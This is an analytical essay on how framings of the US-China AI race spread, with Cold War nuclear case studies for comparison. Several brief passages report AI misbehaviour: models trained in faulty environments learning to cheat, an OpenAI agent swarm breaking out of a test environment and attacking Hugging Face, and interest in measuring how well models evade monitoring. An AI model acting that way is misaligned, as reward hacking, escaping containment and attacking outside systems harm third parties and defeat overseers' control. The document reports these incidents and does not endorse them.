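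People sometimes bring ideas with them when they move from research into government. Jade Leung worked at GovAI and later became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute. But Jason Matheny, who worked on the chip controls against China, also came from Oxford research on existential risk. People who fear an AI catastrophe can conclude either that their country should cooperate with its rival or that it should hold the rival back.

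### How far has each version spread?

One way to measure an argument's uptake is by who uses it and for what. The easiest step is for allies to repeat it, and a harder one is for opponents to use it in their own arguments. After that, governments may write it into official texts, and officials may give it as their reason for a decision. The table applies this scale to the United States because Chinese officials were already promoting cooperation.

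| Version | Repeated by allies | Used by opponents | Written into official US texts | Used to justify a US decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared catastrophe | October 2025: call to ban superintelligence | November 2026: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of shared risks | September 2026, but only as "risks" | November 2026: Bessent's case for talks with China |
| Shared benefit | June 2026: Cambridge essays | November 2026: Trump favours cooperation on AI, according to Xinhua | September 2026, but only as "benefits" | No clear example |
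| Scientific collaboration | March 2024: joint red lines | November 2026: Bessent expects the governments to exchange testing methods | No clear example | No clear example |

The official wording is brief. The White House said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and the Chinese government published almost the same sentence, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Risks" could mean anything from online fraud to human extinction. The call to ban superintelligence has supporters on both the left and the right, but it has not moved past the first step in Washington.

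Most of the evidence for the later steps comes from Bessent, who leads the economic relationship with China and is one of the main officials on AI policy. Before the Sanders event, he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. In June he said the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. On 9 September, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race.

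By 10 November he was defending a dialogue with China as a way to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also hoped the two governments would compare ways of testing advanced models and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Bessent did use the argument, but that doesn't show it changed his mind. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold formal talks on AI, so he had to say something in their favour. Sanders can't take the credit either, since he said on the evening of his own event that he was surprised and delighted that AI safety already seemed to be on the agenda for the leaders' meeting. Bessent's phrase about human judgment resembles Xi's about human control, but neither had to borrow from the other, because Biden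 and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent also kept the race framing. On 20 November he praised an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in major military decisions, and said it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second remark is absorption, because it makes safety a reason to win the race. The first is closer to coexistence, with cooperation on one subject and competition on the rest.

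The United States has also been much more willing to talk to China than to accept global rules. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, a senior White House technology official, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Trump still opposed global regulation on the day of his November 2026 meeting with Xi, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That leaves little room for China's proposed world organisation, or for the middle powers the Cambridge authors have in mind.

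### The cost of agreeing with Beijing

An American who calls for cooperation risks looking like a spokesman for China. Fox News (2026) described Bernie Sanders's guests as officials linked to China's science ministry. Stoll wrote in the Daily Wire that Sanders was working with people close to the Chinese Communist Party (*Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*). The Washington Post's editorial page called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous "fantasy". Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded American Edge Project, said that China was using propaganda to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

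Xue told the audience that he and Zeng had worked on the committee that drew up China's principles for governing AI. This official connection gave listeners good reason to be careful about his description of Chinese regulation as balanced, although he admitted that it had "weaknesses and problems". But the connection has no bearing on whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and Tegmark and Krueger, who have no such role, gave similar warnings.

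Responsible Statecraft described Sanders as the only prominent politician then calling for serious international cooperation on the danger. Fear of attacks like these may have kept others quiet, though many probably disagreed with him. When Hakeem Jeffries called for slower AI development that September, he cited American chief executives, who are much safer for a US politician to cite than Chinese professors.

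The political risk of calling for cooperation also depends on the speaker. Sanders told reporters that "if President Trump can sit down with President Xi," American and Chinese scientists could too (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)). He had a point, but a president who has imposed tariffs on China can talk to its leader at less political risk than a left-wing senator can. The cooperation framing may therefore spread more easily through officials known for being tough on China, such as Bessent, than through its most committed supporters.

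Chinese support can weaken those supporters' position. Xue's own institute at Tsinghua reported the Sanders event as a "joint warning" from American and Chinese scholars (Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026)). In September the state magazine Beijing Review published *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), in which Edemilson Paraná argues that race language helps American companies win investment and avoid regulation. Critics in the United States and Britain had been making that argument long before, but each time a Chinese outlet repeats it, people like Kelly gain another example to cite.

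### What Beijing stands to gain

China's government has practical reasons to like the cooperation framing. According to Paraná's article, Trump and Xi said in September that their countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other". From China, which is short of advanced chips, this sounds partly like a complaint about export controls. A world organisation that China proposed would give it more say over the rules. Calls for openness also suit the Chinese companies that give their models away.

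Chinese leaders could still mean what they say about safety. A party that wants to control what its citizens read has little reason to want an AI system that nobody controls, which makes Xi's language about human control more believable. The party's statements to its own members are better evidence of its views than its statements to foreigners, and the *Qiushi* article of November 2026, which warned that AI could threaten human survival, appeared in a journal written mainly for officials. Even so, the published wording of the September agreement does not require China or the United States to slow anything down.

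### Is cooperation naive?

In June, Bessent gave the sceptics' explanation of China's friendliness. He said the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead", so America had to stay ahead. If he is right, America would not get better relations by giving up its lead.

The history only partly fits his explanation. Beijing kept asking for talks as the gap between the two countries' models narrowed. If weakness were its only motive, its interest should have started to fade. But China is still behind, so nobody can yet say how it would behave if it were ahead.

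Other sceptics share Aschenbrenner's fear of cheating, which is a serious objection to a ban on superintelligence. Zeng partly accepted this objection when he told the Sanders audience that consensus was no longer enough and that the world needed technically feasible measures. The objection is much weaker against exchanging warnings about accidents or comparing safety tests. Two governments that distrust each other have more need of such contacts, and neither would fall behind in the race by exchanging warnings, although shared test results could reveal something about a model's abilities.

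The Internet Governance Project sees a contradiction within the AI industry. It points out that Anthropic supported the July letter calling for an international effort, which could hardly work without China, while also wanting to deny China advanced chips. These positions are in tension, but a government can restrict a rival and bargain with it at the same time. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. Three days later Trump and Xi met, and Bessent returned with the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. An agreement to limit how quickly either country could develop AI would be a much harder test of whether restriction and bargaining can coexist.

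## Have framings that redefine winning gained ground?

By July 2025 the US government had redefined winning the AI race as getting the rest of the world to use American technology. Other attempts to redefine winning have had less success. The argument that safe AI is also more competitive appears in official documents but has had little visible effect on decisions. Since September 2026, several leaders of rival AI companies have come to support a proposal that the companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become, but no government seems to have adopted it.

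### Does safety sell?

According to the safety-as-capability argument, the developer that best understands and controls its models should end up selling the most, because each improvement in reliability lets customers hand over more work. A bank can't let an AI agent make payments if the agent sometimes invents account numbers, and a hospital can't rely on a system that nobody can correct.

Chatbots are the best example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers worked on this technique to get AI to do what people want. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* credits it with making conversational systems such as ChatGPT possible.

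But training that makes a model more useful can also make it less safe. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks such as writing code. The company has evidence that faulty environments helped cause some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. If an environment rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat. Customers will probably notice that the model writes better code long before they notice that it cheats.

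Anthropic is the obvious commercial test, because it has built its reputation on safety. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations), calls it the world's most valuable AI start-up, so a company can evidently talk a lot about safety and still do well. But Anthropic's models are also among the most capable, so its success doesn't show that customers pay extra for safety. Customers may also mean different things by "safety". Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some people see models with downloadable weights as the safer choice. A business can run such a model on its own computers, which protects its data but doesn't make the model easier to control.

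Investors seem to expect caution to cost money. AI stocks fell in September 2026 after the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, though investors may have been reacting to the executives' warnings rather than to the prospect of a slowdown. A better test, which nobody seems to have published, would compare OpenAI's sales before and after July 2026, when a swarm of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. If customers cared about control, some should have moved to competitors with better records.

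Of all buyers, the military ought to care most about safety, and the Pentagon has long had a standard for deciding how much risk is acceptable in a system. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have got around such standards by citing an arms race with China and by giving established engineering terms, such as "safety case", looser meanings. They call this "safety revisionism". If they are right, a company can win contracts by sounding safe without meeting those standards. The paper doesn't count contracts, so it can't show how often this happens.

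Khlaaf and Myers West compare today's developers with Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in daily life. He was working during a real arms race with the Soviet Union, so rivalry does not require abandoning safety thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West add that lower standards would give adversaries weaknesses to exploit and could leave America worse off against China. Two strong critics of the race framing therefore make their own safety-as-capability argument.

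Voters do seem to reward candidates who propose AI safety rules. In Toscano and Stone's experiment, candidates gained support if they wanted to make AI companies liable for harming children. This gives politicians a reason to propose such rules, but it doesn't directly reward companies for a good safety record.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic uses the phrase "race to the top" for the idea that one company's safety work can improve a whole industry. A company adopts a costly practice and wins praise from customers, employees or journalists. Its competitors then copy the practice so they don't look careless.

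AI companies seem to have copied each other to some extent. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was also asking companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the companies may all have been responding to that request.

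A clearer example came in November 2026, with OpenAI in the lead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures showing how quickly the company's models had been improving. He wrote that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who often criticises the company, thanked him and added, "More than Anthropic did!" On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures too, saying that he was "responding in kind" (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is good evidence that one company's openness led another to follow, although a company gives up much less by publishing a chart than by delaying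 a model.

Anthropic has also described AI as a contest with a permanent winner. *The three main doctrines* quotes a presentation for investors in which the company predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". If so, it would matter little whether the losers copied the leaders' safety practices.

The race to the top also doesn't seem to include China. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a RAND draft, in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. As Transformer summarises it, authoritarian countries could then share the economic benefits if they became democracies, or face a stronger military if they did not. Amodei can want American companies to imitate one another and Chinese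 companies to fall behind without contradicting himself, but this leaves the race between countries in place.

### Winning by adoption

The diffusion framing has done much better in Washington. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) explains why the definition of winning matters for policy, describing three competing ideas of victory, each with its own export policy.

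| What winning means | What a government should do with its AI |
|---|---|
| Military superiority | Guard the best models and chips closely, even from countries that might leak them |
| Economic supremacy | Sell as widely as possible |
| A larger sphere of influence | Sell on conditions that tie other countries to its side |

Biden's "diffusion rule" belongs in the last row despite its name, because it gave countries different access to chips depending on their relationship with Washington. David Sacks's definition is closest to the economic one, which fits his preference that China use American chips rather than make its own.

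Which definition of winning makes most sense depends partly on facts nobody knows yet. If AI turns out to be much more useful in war than in business, a country can keep its best systems secret and still benefit from them. If most of the value comes from economic growth, a lead is worth little until businesses use the systems. AI Frontiers also points out that a country gains less from secrecy if rivals can soon offer an equally good model.

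Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, made the main academic case for adoption in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that a general-purpose technology changes the balance of power only when it spreads through a whole economy, which takes decades and needs many ordinary engineers more than a few brilliant inventors. In the late 19th century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States spread machine tools through more of its industries and became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Ding argues it didn't because American businesses put computers to wider use.

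The Japanese example supports adoption at home but counts against Sacks's test, because Japan sold its electronics all over the world and still did not overtake the United States. Sacks could reply that AI gives its supplier more power over foreign customers than a television does, because the supplier can cut them off. That may be true, but it is an argument about influence rather than productivity, the subject of Ding's history.

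The two kinds of adoption also differ in whether one country's gain is the other's loss. American hospitals and factories can use AI well without making Chinese ones use it any worse. But if 80 percent of the world runs on American technology, at most 20 percent can run on Chinese technology. Sacks has therefore changed the prize but kept the race zero-sum. China's AI+ plan mostly concerns adoption at home. Kwan Yee Ng of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Transformer that this approach suits a country with strong industries, plenty of specialised data and many moderately skilled engineers. These would be good reasons for China to follow it even without competition from the United States.

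Ding's evidence comes from a few cases in which technology spread slowly. Someone who expects AGI soon would say that AI able to do a whole job needs much less retraining and reorganisation than electricity did, so it could spread in a few years. Even then, the country with the most businesses ready to use it might gain more than the country that invented it.

### Limits that rivals would share

The newest framing would let companies keep competing, but only below a ceiling. It grew out of Amodei's September 2026 essay on "pacing the frontier", which leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed within a day. Goertzel (2026) notes in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was more cautious than the others and that the White House objected. Martin describes the companies' problem as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, because none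 wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will too.

On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. Under their proposal, companies would agree on limits to how capable AI could become relative to people. They would exceed each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition, which it credits with driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

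Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress with perplexity, an idea that Pachocki had put forward the week before. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then over N words:

- loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N
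- perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, equivalent to choosing between ten equally likely words. Better models score lower, so companies would agree not to go below a certain number. This limit is attractive partly because perplexity reflects better methods as well as more chips. A limit on computing power alone would miss a company that learned to train a stronger model on the same hardware.

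Kaplan welcomed the idea but gave three reasons why perplexity would not be enough. The most convincing is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. In the figures he used, reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

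Kaplan also objects that companies could respond by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, or by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. These measures are closer to the actual dangers, but they may be harder to compare between companies, and a company could get a low capability score by not testing its model very hard. Pachocki had already proposed combining loss with other measurements, so the two disagree less than it seems.

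The proposal's gaps are a more serious problem than its choice of measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*). That is a fair description of the text, which does not yet limit anything. But the companies have accepted some delays. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused development of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of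 its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

The companies' motives are also open to doubt. Cory Doctorow, a critic of big technology companies, argues in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026) that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and get protection from China, and that warnings about superintelligence could help them do both. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, the super PAC he helped launch. But a limit can be useful even if its supporters profit from it, and their motives would matter much less if an outside body could check the limit.

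### When safety becomes a reason to win

The clearest example of absorption is Scott Bessent's claim in spring 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He took the word "safety" from people who worry about dangerous AI and used it to support a conclusion he already held. He named no danger that the American standard would prevent, and his sentence would work just as well with "prosperity" or "freedom" in place of "safety".

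OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published that September, is a less clear case. It proposes international standards, and one section is headed "The United States should lead". But it also asks for common measurements and a shared way of reporting incidents, which would still be useful if another country led. It uses the race framing to make safety measures acceptable in Washington, much as Chuck Schumer did in 2023. OpenAI was also trying to create the self-improving AI it wanted rules for, since the same document lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's goals.

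Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. People often cite these new names as another example of absorption, although strictly speaking both governments gave up the rival's word, "safety", instead of taking it over. Britain's new word, "security", does fit a race more easily, since a security threat usually comes from an enemy, while a safety problem can come from one's own product. But a name is poor evidence of what an institute does. The British minister responsible said that the institute's work would not change, though it would concentrate on serious threats and leave aside bias and free speech.

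### How far has each framing spread?

The scale used for the cooperation framing gives very different results here.

| Framing | Repeated by allies | Used by opponents | Written into official US texts | Used to justify a US decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as capability | 2026: Arbel and Tokson | 2025: critics of the race framing | July 2025: AI Action Plan | No clear example |
| Diffusion | 2025: Nvidia | March 2025: OpenAI, which also wanted strict chip controls | July 2025: AI Action Plan | July 2025: programme to export American AI |
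| Agreed limits | September 2026: heads of rival AI companies | No clear example | No clear example | No clear example |

The AI Action Plan directly makes the safety-as-capability argument. It says advanced AI is hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake because developers poorly understand their models, and it recommends research on interpreting and controlling AI. But the plan's main measures were about building faster and regulating less. The diffusion framing gained more ground. On the day the White House released the plan, Trump signed an order creating a programme to export complete packages of American AI technology.

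The diffusion framing may have spread because officials could adopt it without giving up anything. They could keep talking about a race, and American companies would sell more. The agreed-limits framing would require much more of the companies and has spread least, though it is also only a few months old. But compatibility with the race can't be the whole explanation, because the safety-as-capability framing is just as compatible and has had little effect. Sacks had a job in the White House and an argument that suited Nvidia, and those advantages may have mattered more than the framing itself.

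A framing that spreads because it is compatible with the race story is unlikely to displace that story. More than a year after the plan made adoption the goal, Trump was still saying that whoever wins AI wins.

### Does the pressure for speed remain?

Critics say redefining winning does not make anyone slow down. According to Mills, Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over the next five years, and the leading laboratories will have to outpace their competitors to earn that money back. OpenAI and Anthropic also want to sell shares to the public, though Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. Kokotajlo thinks companies should stop using their computing power to improve their models, which would force a slowdown however anyone defined winning.

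This objection is strong against the diffusion framing, which moves some of the pressure from inventing AI to releasing it. A government that wants the world to adopt American technology before Chinese alternatives has a reason to approve new models quickly. The objection is weaker against agreed limits, which would directly slow the companies that kept to them.

The reply is that the kind of pressure matters. In a race to AGI, a company that pauses for a month might lose everything, so it might not dare to stop and fix a dangerous fault. In a contest for customers, it can fix the fault because it loses only about a month's advantage, and it may win some of that back if its product is more reliable. This benefit disappears if the company's leaders talk about adoption but privately believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate.

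Small delays could also matter more as AI development speeds up. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. If each model takes six months to build, the wait makes the cycle about 8 percent longer. If AI did enough of the research to shorten the cycle to two weeks, the same wait would double it. Anthropic would then be most tempted to break its rule, because a competitor without one could be improving its models twice as fast.

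## How were dominant framings displaced in earlier rivalries?

During the Cold War, American officials stopped saying that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, agreed to limit missile defences, and described their rival in milder language, but they kept competing with it throughout. The best-documented changes of framing concern nuclear weapons. These cases are not a random sample, because historians tend to write about campaigns that achieved something. They can show how a framing is displaced, but not how often rival framings succeed.

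### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground and prevent retaliation. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, spoke of "the years of the gap" and made the gap a theme of his presidential campaign.

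The belief had already survived one refutation. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes an earlier scare over a bomber gap. Analysts expected 500 Soviet bombers by 1961, partly because the Soviets had flown the same planes past foreign observers repeatedly at a 1955 air show. CIA economists then worked out that Soviet factories could not be building that many. Other analysts decided the Soviets must have switched to missiles, and the predicted number stayed at 500.

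Several groups kept the missile gap story going. Air Force officials leaked the highest estimates to journalists. President Eisenhower doubted the gap but could not fully explain why without revealing secret spy flights. In early 1960 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to tell senators how many missiles the Soviets were likely to have. According to the historian John Prados, Senator Stuart Symington then asked him to divide 36 by 12, and The New York Times reported that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet advantage. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also fed the story by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

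Official estimates supported the missile gap for most of the years people believed in it, though it is often remembered as a belief that outlived the evidence against it. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) gives the estimates. In December 1957 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960 it expected 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 it cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and Fred Kaplan puts the real number that year at four. Analysts had not taken the lack of evidence for missile bases to mean there were none. The public also compared Soviet figures, which were mostly for what the country could build, with American figures for what the government planned to build.

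New information ended the belief that the Soviet Union led the United States in missiles. Roswell Gilpatric, Kennedy's deputy defence secretary, told WGBH that officials had concluded by February or March 1961 that America was ahead. Day is more cautious in *Of myths and missiles*, dating definitive proof that no missiles were hidden in Siberia to a satellite mission in late 1961. In October 1961 Gilpatric announced American superiority in a speech Kennedy had approved, according to Time's *Our Real Strength*.

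Reeves reports in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* that Kennedy then promised to do whatever it took "to protect our lead". Officials now described the United States as ahead rather than behind, but they still described a race. The country went on to build about 1,000 long-range missiles. The historian Tim Naftali says that Kennedy asked why it needed so many and got a political answer, which was that nobody wanted to risk falling behind later. In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, Preble (2004) blames Kennedy's administration more directly. He argues that it kept the myth alive to justify a build-up, which began with defence budget increases of more than 15 percent.

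Historians also disagree about what started the scare. The CIA paper says the estimates "contributed" to it but "did not cause it", and points to Sputnik and public comparisons of the two countries' forces. Fred Kaplan emphasises the Air Force, whose budget depended on the threat. Prados adds that the CIA had an interest too, because it wanted a role in military analysis.

Correcting the story also carried a risk. Naftali believes that when American officials publicly called Khrushchev's bluff, he put more pressure on the United States around the world, and that this led to the Cuban missile crisis.

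### Newspaper editorials after the Cuban missile crisis

The Cuban missile crisis may also have weakened the broader Cold War framing, in which the United States had to resist communism everywhere because a loss in one country would lead to losses in others. *How Dominant Narratives Rise and Fall* (Krebs, 2015) measured this framing in nearly 9,100 editorials from The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune between 1945 and 1991. Coders answered 14 questions about each editorial, such as whether it portrayed the communist world as united. They agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.49), so small changes from year to year mean little.

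Krebs (2015), in *Tracing the Cold War consensus*, finds that the consensus formed during the 1950s and was already eroding before American combat troops arrived in Vietnam in 1965, although historians usually say the Vietnam War destroyed it. He argues that failure tends to protect a dominant framing, while success gives politicians room to depart from it. During the Korean War, for example, Republican critics attacked President Truman for not containing communism consistently enough, rather than asking whether the United States needed to contain it everywhere, and their attack strengthened the framing.

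The American reaction to DeepSeek fits this pattern, since politicians treated a Chinese success as a reason to race harder. But the Cuban crisis is difficult to interpret because Krebs counts it as a triumph, yet it also terrified people, and we can't tell from one event whether relief or fear changed the editorials. Duck of Minerva's *Donald Trump and the Narrative of US National Security* (2017) also expresses doubt that his method would work with today's more fragmented media, and notes that elite and popular views can differ for a long time.

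### How arms control ideas reached Moscow

In the 1960s many officials in the United States and the Soviet Union saw missile defences as a shield. American arms control experts argued that these defences were dangerous. If one country could shoot down incoming missiles, its rival might doubt its own ability to retaliate. The rival would then build more missiles, and in a crisis it might fire first. The experts therefore thought both countries were safer if both stayed vulnerable to attack.

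*The emergence of cooperation* (1992) traces the spread of this idea. Economists, physicists and strategists developed it in the late 1950s, and a 1961 collection of their essays sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies. They also discussed it with Soviet scientists. Two Americans presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race at the 1964 Pugwash conference, an international meeting of scientists, and a Soviet-American study group met for ten years from 1965. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still argued for missile defences in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited them.

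This sequence suggests influence but does not prove it. *The emergence of cooperation* lists other Soviet motives, including fear of America's technological edge, a wish to lock in equality with the United States, and the prospect of spending the savings on the civilian economy.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) shows that some American officials behind the treaty never accepted the experts' argument. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, expected American electronics to produce a far better defence than the Soviets could build, and he wanted 12 sites. But in August 1969 the first phase survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and his deputy decided that Congress would not pay for the rest, so they began to favour a treaty that would hold the Soviets to the same low number. When the Senate later seemed more willing to pay, the Pentagon pushed for four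 American sites to every Soviet one.

The final treaty allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one, and permitted research on new defences. Because officials like Laird insisted, it also let either country withdraw, and the United States did so in 2002.

These accounts are reasonably compatible. The experts made it respectable to limit defences, and Congress gave the experts' opponents a reason to agree. Supporters of the treaty could therefore keep different framings. Some thought it banned a dangerous technology, while others thought it would delay the Soviets until America could pull ahead.

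### The freeze movement and Reagan's language

When Ronald Reagan became president in 1981, his administration wanted to modernise America's nuclear weapons before it negotiated. The nuclear freeze movement wanted both superpowers to immediately stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York.

*Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (Knopf 2018) concludes that the nuclear freeze movement made the Reagan administration start arms talks earlier than it had intended, although the freeze never became policy. More generally, Knopf finds that protest can put arms control on the agenda but has little influence on the details once serious negotiations begin. He has a personal interest in the question because he took part in the movement as a student, but he claims only a modest effect for it.

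Reagan's language became more conciliatory, but unevenly. In April 1982 he said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and attacked the nuclear freeze in the same speech. Later that month he proposed a missile defence programme to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". This was close to absorption, because he used the protesters' goal to justify a new military programme. In January 1984 he gave a much friendlier speech about what Soviet and American people had in common. In November 1985 he and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, jointly declared that a nuclear war could not be won.

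A researcher who searched only for that last phrase would date the change to 1982, before the "evil empire" speech. The softer tone towards the Soviet Union came later, and there are at least four explanations for it:

- **Protest:** Knopf sees some evidence that the freeze movement brought out Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.
- **Fear:** In November 1983 some Soviet officials may have mistaken a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations for a real attack. Reagan had also been depressed by a television film about nuclear war.
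- **The election:** Reagan was running for a second term in 1984, and a milder tone could reassure voters.
- **Strength:** Reagan's supporters say he had always planned to negotiate once America had rebuilt its forces, which is close to Aschenbrenner's argument for securing a lead before offering China a deal.

Gorbachev took office in March 1985, so he cannot explain Reagan's January 1984 speech, but he probably explains much of what followed. *The rise and fall of the Cold War in comparative perspective* (Lebow, 1999) reports that Western and Russian scholars agree that Gorbachev's policies were the immediate cause of the Cold War's end. Reagan's new language might have achieved little with a different Soviet leader.

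### The ban treaty

Governments with nuclear weapons usually describe them as deterrents that keep the peace. In the 2010s, campaigners and governments without nuclear weapons asked instead what would happen to people if the weapons exploded. No crisis prompted this change in focus. Supporters organised meetings to inform diplomats about the consequences of nuclear war, and in July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning the weapons, though no nuclear-armed state joined.

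Knopf writes that the treaty's supporters expected this and hoped to strengthen the norm against nuclear weapons over time. Earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had also relied mainly on moral arguments. Campaigners against killer robots, whose framing faded from American news after 2015, want a ban too. Knopf speculates that the meetings may have reduced the danger of war more than the treaty did, at least in the short run, because they taught officials what the weapons do. Sceptics can reply that the officials who control the weapons have not changed their policies. The humanitarian framing spread most easily among governments without nuclear weapons.

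### What came first?

| Case | Old framing | Rival framing | Main carriers of the rival | What came first | What changed | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | The Soviets are ahead | America is ahead | CIA analysts and Pentagon officials | New information | Officials claimed a lead by October 1961 | The race framing and the missile build-up |
| Cold War consensus, early 1960s | America must resist communism everywhere | No agreed replacement | Editorial writers and politicians | A frightening crisis that ended well | Editorials moved away from the old framing | Rivalry with the Soviet Union |
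| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences make a country safer | They make war more likely | Scientists and strategists | Contacts between experts | Each country accepted a limit of two sites | Pentagon hopes of an advantage |
| Nuclear freeze, 1981–85 | Build first, negotiate later | Stop building now | A mass movement | Protest, then the scares of 1983 | Talks began earlier, and Reagan's tone softened | No freeze |
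| Ban treaty, 2017 | Nuclear weapons keep the peace | Their effects on people are unacceptable | Campaigners and non-nuclear states | Meetings about the effects of nuclear war | 122 countries voted for a ban | Nuclear powers' policies |

The order of events varies and is sometimes uncertain. *The emergence of cooperation* cites a scholar who noticed that Soviet interest in arms control grew after the Cuban Missile Crisis, so fear may have made Soviet officials more willing to listen to experts.

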